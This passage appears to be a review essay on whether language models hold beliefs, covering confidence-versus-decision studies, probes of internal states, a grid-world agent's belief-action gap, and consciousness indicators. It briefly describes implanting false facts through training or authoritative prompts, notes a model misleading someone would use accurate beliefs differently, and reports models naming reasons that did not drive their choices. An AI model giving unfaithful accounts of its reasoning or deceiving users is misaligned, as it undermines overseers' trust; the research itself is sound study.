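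In one experiment, the models estimated the chances of future events and then bet up to $100 against odds from the forecasting site Metaculus. No model placed more than 79% of its bets on the side its own estimate favoured, and the GPT-4o models often bet against their estimates more than half the time. Most of the models bet sensibly on a coin toss when the odds were wrong, so they could do the arithmetic.

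The models saw the Metaculus forecast only when they bet, and may have revised their estimates in response. But this doesn't easily explain bets on the opposite side. If a model's estimate is 70% and Metaculus's is 45%, moving partway towards 45% still leaves the model above it, so the model should still bet on "yes". Random variation is not enough either, since independent errors around a single estimate would leave reports and bets in agreement at least half the time. The wording of the betting prompt may have had an effect. The prompt that Pal and colleagues reproduce contains one worked example, a bet on "yes", whereas the coin-toss prompt has an example for each side. A model that copied the single example would bet on "yes" whatever it had reported.

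In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues tested only whether a model became more likely to answer without searching as its confidence rose, which is close to Yamin and colleagues' condition that choices should shift in order. They didn't assume a particular confidence level below which a model should search. For most models the relationship was only moderate, and for some combinations of model and measure there was almost none.

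Pal and colleagues also told the models their answers were wrong, to see whether they would defend the ones they were most confident about. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model always became more likely to stand by its answer as its confidence rose, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Changing how confidence was measured could reverse the result. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when the researchers used repeated answers, but −0.89 when they used the probability the model gave to "true". When two measures disagree this much, a mismatch with behaviour may show only that the researchers chose a poor measure.

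### Answering when it would be better to abstain

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models exam questions that they could answer or skip. A correct answer earned 1 point, a skipped question earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ set as high as 100. If c is a model's confidence in its answer, the expected score from answering is c − λ(1 − c), so the model should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1, about 91% when λ is 10 and about 99% when λ is 100. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is −1.2 points when λ is 10 and −19.2 when λ is 100.

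The models hardly ever skipped a question, however large the penalty. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty, which is reasonable, since the penalty for a mistake has no bearing on whether an answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67% with penalties of 10 or more, and its choices matched the rule above only 26% of the time. Every model had a negative average score on these questions, so all of them would have done better by skipping the whole exam. All the scores improved when the researchers applied the rule to the models' stated confidence, so the reports contained useful information that the models didn't act on.

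The prompt may partly explain this result. It included the scoring rules but also the instruction to "provide your best answer", and a model may have followed that instruction instead of trying to score well. Wang and colleagues tried adding a sentence telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain. This made almost no difference, but they kept the request for a best answer.

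It is simpler to say that confidence has little influence on whether these models answer than to suppose that they value answering for its own sake. A model that answers with 80% confidence when the penalty is 100 would have to value answering at more than 19 points, and we could make any behaviour look rational by assuming a convenient desire like this. Yamin and colleagues' test of sufficiency would not detect that confidence has so little influence, because if a model always answers, its decision to answer gives us no further information about which answers are right.

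### The reason a model gives

A model can predict its own decisions well and still explain them badly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most to the choice. In one version, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the aim was the best outcome for patients over five years. Other versions concerned public policy and software.

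The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute from its choices in 400 problems. Suppose the weights are 1.4 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for adherence. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, two levels better on safety and one level worse on adherence, and the two are equally durable. Efficacy adds 1.4 in favour of A, safety adds 2 and adherence subtracts 0.5. The total of 2.9 favours A, and Freedman and Toni would count safety as the attribute that drove the choice.

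These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of choices in new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches occurred in 42% of cases when the top two attributes contributed almost equally, compared with 11% when one was clearly ahead. Some mismatches might also have occurred because the model named the attribute it generally weighs most heavily. In the example above, that would be efficacy, although safety contributed more to that choice.

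In 314 cases where the inferred driver differed from the attribute the model had named, the researchers tested whether the driver mattered by removing one or the other from the problem. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the named attribute. This is better evidence than psychologists usually have about people's explanations. Nisbett and Wilson could compare groups of shoppers, but they couldn't have the same shopper choose among the same stockings again with no memory of the first choice.

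When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random. The result is also compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because reporting how likely something is differs from reporting what caused a choice. People, too, are often better at stating probabilities than at explaining their choices.

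### Why the results differ

Differences in model strength explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models were more consistent, and their set included GPT-5.6 Terra, which is much newer than anything Pal and colleagues tested. Among Pal and colleagues' seven models, performance on a task correlated only moderately with consistency (0.51 on average), and GPT-4o mini defended its confident answers more reliably than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smolin and Wilder also tested DeepSeek V3.2, as did Wang and colleagues, who found that its choices on the hardest questions matched its stated confidence only 18% of the time under high penalties.

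The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder asked about a patient, a player or an experiment, presented two options side by side, and used thresholds no higher than 33.3%. Wang and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers, and required them to be at least 91% confident under high penalties. A model that can weigh the risk of kidney disease may still be strongly inclined to answer any question it gets.

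Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Suppose a model is told to screen anyone with a risk above 33.3%, but it screens only those above 60%. Every patient it screens still has a higher estimated risk than every patient it doesn't, so concordance could be high. Wang and colleagues would count its decision on every patient between 33.3% and 60% as a mistake. Smolin and Wilder's separate check on thresholds detects such errors, so it is better evidence than concordance that their strongest model follows its instructions.

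We could separate these explanations by giving GPT-5.6 Terra the exam with penalties and using a prompt that presents answering and skipping as equal options. If it still hardly ever skipped a question, the strength of the model could not explain the difference between the two studies.

### The model or the conversation

A model's answers vary partly because the text it generates before answering can differ between conversations. When it reasons about a patient, it may focus on his age in one conversation and his diabetes in another. A belief might therefore belong to the model, which is the same in every conversation, or to the model together with the text of one conversation.

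Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate passages of reasoning for each of 30 cases in each domain, and give a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation among a model's 25 answers to a case depended on which passage came before them. Reports that followed the same passage as a decision usually predicted that decision better than reports that followed a different passage, though both were useful.

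The figure leaves out differences between cases. A model may consistently give one patient a much higher risk than another, so the figure doesn't mean that half of what a model believes comes from the conversation. The result resembles the distinction between a standing belief and a judgement, since the model has much the same knowledge in every conversation but its conclusion depends partly on what it has just considered.

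If beliefs belong partly to conversations, some of the mismatch that Yamin and colleagues found was to be expected. They took reports and decisions from separate conversations, so they would have been comparing a report of one belief with a decision based on a slightly different one. This explanation doesn't apply to the exam with penalties, where a model gave its answer and its confidence in the same response.

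Wilder raises a harder version of the question. Suppose a model plays a cautious doctor in one conversation and a reckless gambler in another, and gives different probabilities for the same event. We might say that the model is a platform that can simulate several agents, each with its own beliefs, in which case the conflicting answers need not count against either agent. Or we might say that it is one agent that, like an actor, has its own beliefs whichever role it plays. Then at least one of the answers may be part of the performance, and we would need to find out what the model reports and does when it isn't playing a role.

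## Whether a language model uses what it represents

If a model gives one probability when playing a cautious doctor and another when playing a reckless gambler, researchers can look inside it for a state that stays the same in both roles. They can record and change any number the model computes, which nobody can do with the woman at the river. But a state that matches the facts counts as a belief only if the model also uses it.

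Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend examining a model's internals because bets and scoring rules are poor ways to measure its beliefs. A model can't receive money we promise to pay it for accurate forecasts, and even if it could, the money might not affect its forecasts. They look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a level of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes.

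### How a probe reads a model

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations. It updates these lists in a series of stages called layers, moving information from earlier words to later ones. It then uses the last word's final list to calculate how likely each possible next word is.

A probe is a separate, much smaller program trained to predict one thing from these activations. To build a probe for truth, researchers label many sentences as true or false, feed the sentences to the model and record its activations at a chosen layer. They adjust the probe until its predictions match the labels, then test it on new sentences. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentences.

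The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where z = w<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + … + b

Here each a is an activation, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Real models have thousands of activations for each word, but suppose there are only two, and the probe has learned weights of 1.5 and −0.5, with b equal to 0. If "Paris is in France" produces activations of 2 and 1, z is 2.5 and the probe gives a probability of about 0.92 that the sentence is true. If "Penguins can fly" produces −1 and 1, z is −2 and the probability is about 0.12.

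Simple probes have an advantage over powerful ones, which might learn associations that the model's activations don't encode. If the activations recorded only which words a sentence contained, a large enough probe could still learn that "Paris" and "France" belong together, and we would wrongly attribute that knowledge to the model.

Even a simple probe that never makes a mistake shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. Similarly, a tree's rings record its age, and a forester can count them, but the tree doesn't use that record when it puts out leaves.

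### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a belief-like representation. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the state is consistent across logically related sentences and different wordings of the same claim.
- Uniformity: the state encodes truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
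- Use: the model tends to rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write.

Levinstein and Herrmann include accuracy among their criteria for belief because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. But a probe can score highly by detecting something that correlates with truth, such as whether a sentence is easy to verify online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes that were very accurate on sentences without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

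Researchers can check coherence even when they don't know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, many things other than beliefs are coherent, such as a record of what is true in an imaginary world.

Uniformity matters partly because it makes beliefs easier for us to read. A person whose brain stored beliefs about cities and numbers differently would still have both kinds of belief, but a probe trained on one kind would not help us read the other. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) found that the pattern for truth can differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity in the models of the time.

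An internal state could be accurate, coherent and uniform and still make no difference to what the model writes. To test whether the model uses the state, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone who is going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researchers alter the model's activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the state.

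Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test and found that altering such states could make a model treat a true statement as false. But calling a statement true or false is only a report, whereas the umbrella test requires the model to use the state to give advice about something else. The umbrella test's results can be hard to interpret without knowing the model's goals, because a model that is trying to mislead someone needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does but will use them to give different advice.

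### Detecting an error without correcting it

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied a case in which probes work almost perfectly but reveal little about what a model will do. They gave four small models partly worked arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some problems, they had replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number one too high or ten times too large. The model then had to continue from there.

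The researchers trained probes to detect these errors. They measured the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen problem with an error than to one without. This chance was over 0.98 for every model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It was still over 0.91 for a kind of error that the researchers had left out of the probes' training.

Yet the same probes could not predict which errors would change the model's final answer from right to wrong, scoring between 0.47 and 0.53 on that task. In their standard mode, the models also never expressed doubt unprompted. When they had to state their confidence in a set format, they gave only two values and were wrong about equally often at both.

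The prediction result is weaker evidence than it looks for the title's suggestion that the models detect errors without reporting them. Every problem in that comparison contained an error, so a probe trained to detect errors should give them all high scores, whether or not the error led to a wrong answer. A probe trained to predict wrong answers might have done better. The models also solved only 23% to 31% of the error-free problems, so there were few correct answers that an error could have changed to wrong ones.

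In another experiment, Goel and colleagues had the model redo the earlier step when a probe detected an error, then continue from the new result. The probes then detected errors on only 32% to 39% of the problems, down from 96% to 100%, but the final answers were no more accurate. So the state the probes read may not have caused the wrong answers. Goel and colleagues claim only that the information is decodable. To test whether it affects the answer, they would have to change the activations without changing the text.

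### Why reading the inside depends on behaviour

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein defend part of the claim that models have beliefs. They ask whether a model has internal representations of the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations. One of their examples is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein cite other studies to argue that models' outputs depend on their internal states, as Fodor's theory requires, and that models' representations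 of colours and directions mirror the relations between actual colours and directions.

Sceptics reply that a model can't represent the world because its training rewards it only for predicting the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses the goal of a system's training with the way the system achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors only for leaving more descendants, but having some true beliefs helped them do that.

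Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have dispositions to act. They think the way models play games suggests the kind of planning that belief and desire make possible, but doesn't settle the matter. So although they have defended the part of the claim that Fodor and Dretske would care about most, they leave open whether models have the dispositions that matter most on Stalnaker's definition.

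Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt, in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, that more probing would fill this gap. A model might accept a claim as a premise without believing it. The state behind that acceptance could still influence what the model writes, apply to many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could pass for a belief under Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Philosophers usually distinguish acceptance from belief by changing the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and a probe that sorts sentences into true and false doesn't do this. It would also be hard to discover with a probe that a model's beliefs are fragmented, because fragmentation shows up only across many situations.

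They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish find things in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Researchers had studied these fish by applying signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly resemble communication from other fish, whereas prey disturbs only a small part of the field. They then applied more local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

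The disagreement is smaller than it may seem, because Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use already involves behaviour, and Friedman and Duede don't want to give up probes. They mainly object to testing a state in too few situations. A researcher could answer this objection by changing the prompt so that a mistake would have worse consequences, then checking whether the state changes along with the model's decision. Behaviour alone wouldn't be enough either, since two women can carry umbrellas because of different combinations of belief and desire.

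### A key, a door and a wall

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, combined probes with a record of the model's choices. They had OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-20b move through a nine-by-nine text grid to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole map and whether it had the key, but not its previous moves. It wrote out its reasoning and then chose to go left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs, and also made the model choose a move before any reasoning.

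To estimate what the model believed, the researchers used probes for its location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They applied the probes to the activations at the end of the prompt and again at the end of the reasoning, and combined the outputs into a probability for each of the game's 142 possible states.

They inferred what the model valued from its moves. Their method assumes that the model is more likely to make a move the more it values the state the move leads to:

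P(a | s) = e<sup>g(s<sub>a</sub>)</sup> / Σ e<sup>g(s<sub>b</sub>)</sup>

Here s is the current state, s<sub>a</sub> is the state that move a leads to, g is the value of a state, and the sum covers all four moves. If moving right leads to a state worth 2 and the other three moves lead to states worth 0, the model should move right about 71% of the time. The researchers chose the values that best fit the model's actual moves.

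They used both estimates to calculate the regret of each move, which is how much less value it brings than the best move would. They averaged this over the states that were possible according to the probes, then divided it into two parts. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by not making the move that is best given its uncertain belief. The value of knowing the state is what the model could gain, on average, by learning the true state before it moves.

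Suppose the probes indicate that the model is in either cell A or cell B. In A, going right is worth 1 and going up is worth 0, and in B it is the other way round. The model goes up:

| | Belief: 90% A | Belief: 60% A |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of going right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected value of going up | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected value if it knew its cell | 1 | 1 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.8 | 0.2 |
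| Value of knowing the cell | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total regret | 0.9 | 0.6 |

In the 90% column, most of the regret comes from acting against the belief, since going right was clearly the better choice.

In the experiment, the average belief-action gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. The value of knowing the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so total regret fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. The probabilities from the probes also became more spread out. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's moves more consistent with its belief about where it is without making that belief more precise.

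They also examined three decisions where the model moved into a wall or another blocked cell. When they showed it the same map and asked whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes all three times. This resembles the man who went upstairs to use his computer during a power cut. But the researchers note that the question may have drawn out information the model had not used when it moved. The model also chooses its words partly at random, so these moves may have been rare slips. We would learn more by giving it each map a hundred times and counting how often it chose the blocked direction.

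### How far to trust the gap

The probes were much less accurate at predicting the model's location after it had reasoned. On states outside their training data, they predicted the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, compared with 2.6% for guessing. They were within one cell of the right answer 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

The model may still be as certain of its location as it was before. The probes read activations only at the last three pieces of text before the move, and those activations may mostly represent which way to go. The model can still use information about its location from earlier in the text.

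If so, the gap could shrink without any improvement in the model's choices. In the table above, the model makes the same move in both columns, but the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because the decoded belief is vaguer. The researchers' results are consistent with this. Before reasoning, the gap was 0.514 for decisions where all the probes were right, but only 0.316 for states that were new to the probes, where the decoded belief was much more uncertain. These two sets of decisions may differ in other ways.

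The estimates of value are also shaky. After reasoning, they predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves from new states, compared with 29.2% before reasoning and 25% for guessing, so a move that looks inconsistent with them may only show that the estimates are wrong. The researchers fitted the values using the true state of the game, so if the model misjudged that state and acted sensibly on its mistake, their method would count the mistake as a strange preference. They also estimated the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two sets may not be on the same scale. A change of scale can't explain why the gap falls from 69% to 46% of total regret, but a vaguer decoded belief can.

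Other results from the study are stronger evidence that something besides belief drives the model's choices. For some decisions, the researchers stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and asked which move it preferred and what was true of the map. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers about the map changed at the same time in only 14 of those cases.

They also gave the model reasoning that it had written for a different map position. The model usually preferred the move that matched this reasoning, giving it an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had made from the actual position. The conclusion it had apparently just reached influenced its choice more than the map did.

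Changing its activations had much less effect. Pushing them towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random change of the same size did. However, these edits were meant to change the model's choice, not its representation of where it was. The test that Herrmann and Levinstein describe would require making the model represent an open path as a wall and seeing whether it goes another way.

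### False claims in a prompt and false facts from training

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, had more success in changing a model's answers by altering its internal states. They put false claims into prompts, for example that according to the BBC the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. As the model reasoned, they copied its internal states into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe what each state represented. If the model wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present in that state. They call the proportion of states in which an answer is present that answer's dominance.

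The experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The dominance of the false answer was subtracted from that of the true answer, so a negative difference means the false answer was more dominant. Gemma's median difference was 0.34 when the prompt only mentioned the false answer in passing, and −0.35 when the prompt asserted it. Llama's median difference fell from 0.49 to 0.21. A false claim from an encyclopedia had more effect than one from an anonymous Reddit post.

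The researchers then strengthened the answer the model had not chosen. This moved its preference in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. That is evidence that the model uses what it represents, but the researchers counted any shift in the relative likelihood of the two answers, even if the model still gave the same answer.

It is less clear that they changed a belief. A model working out why New York can't be the capital of France also has to represent New York. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over the whole answer to reduce this problem. When the prompt told Gemma to treat the user's statements as authoritative, the median difference fell to −0.49. Gemma may have come to believe the false claims, or, as Friedman and Duede's worry about acceptance suggests, it may only have accepted them as premises, as a juror accepts the judge's instructions.

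A claim in a prompt lasts only as long as the conversation, but researchers can also use training to implant a false fact in the model itself. Slocum and colleagues (2025) measured the "belief depth" of implanted facts by how robust they are and how far they generalise. For example, a model trained on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may have learned only to repeat it. It may then say "Rome" when asked directly but still send a tourist to Paris to see the tower. If the model uses the claim in its reasoning, it should plan a trip to Rome, and it shouldn't drop the claim as soon as someone questions it. Testing these behaviours is better than asking where the tower is. Researchers also know where the information came from, which is an advantage over most studies of belief.

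### Consciousness and moral status

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues designed their experiments to test for HOT-3, one of the indicators of consciousness that Patrick Butlin and colleagues proposed in 2023, based on scientific theories of it. HOT-3 comes from higher-order theories, which hold roughly that a mental state is conscious if the mind represents itself as being in that state. To meet it, an agent must have beliefs that guide its actions, and must tend to revise those beliefs in response to monitoring its own mind.

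To test for monitoring, the researchers showed each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant a particular answer had been in its own states. They didn't explain the labels, and the model then had to label new questions. On factual questions, the models chose the right label 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On questions about which person or thing a pronoun refers to, Llama scored barely above chance.

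A model could do this by finding patterns in the wording of the questions, so the researchers inserted an internal state that represented the false answer without changing the text. Gemma then gave the highest label to the false answer's dominance 47% of the time, up from 17%, so its labels depended at least partly on its internal state. The experiment shows that models can sometimes detect their own states, but it doesn't show that they revise their beliefs as a result, which HOT-3 also requires. The researchers call this part of their evidence preliminary.

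They also say that meeting the indicator wouldn't prove that a model is conscious. If consciousness depends only on processing information in the right way, a system that meets more indicators is more likely to be conscious. Someone who rejects that assumption has little reason to change their mind because of this result. Schwitzgebel's belief*, for instance, could guide what a model does without the model experiencing anything.

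We can learn even less from the result about moral status, or whether a model's interests matter for its own sake. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that being harmed is at least partly a matter of having one's desires frustrated, and add that consciousness may also be necessary. The experiments measured which of two answers prevailed inside a model, not whether it wanted anything. Failing the test also wouldn't rule out that a model can be harmed, since a newborn baby can be hurt even though it probably can't monitor its own beliefs.
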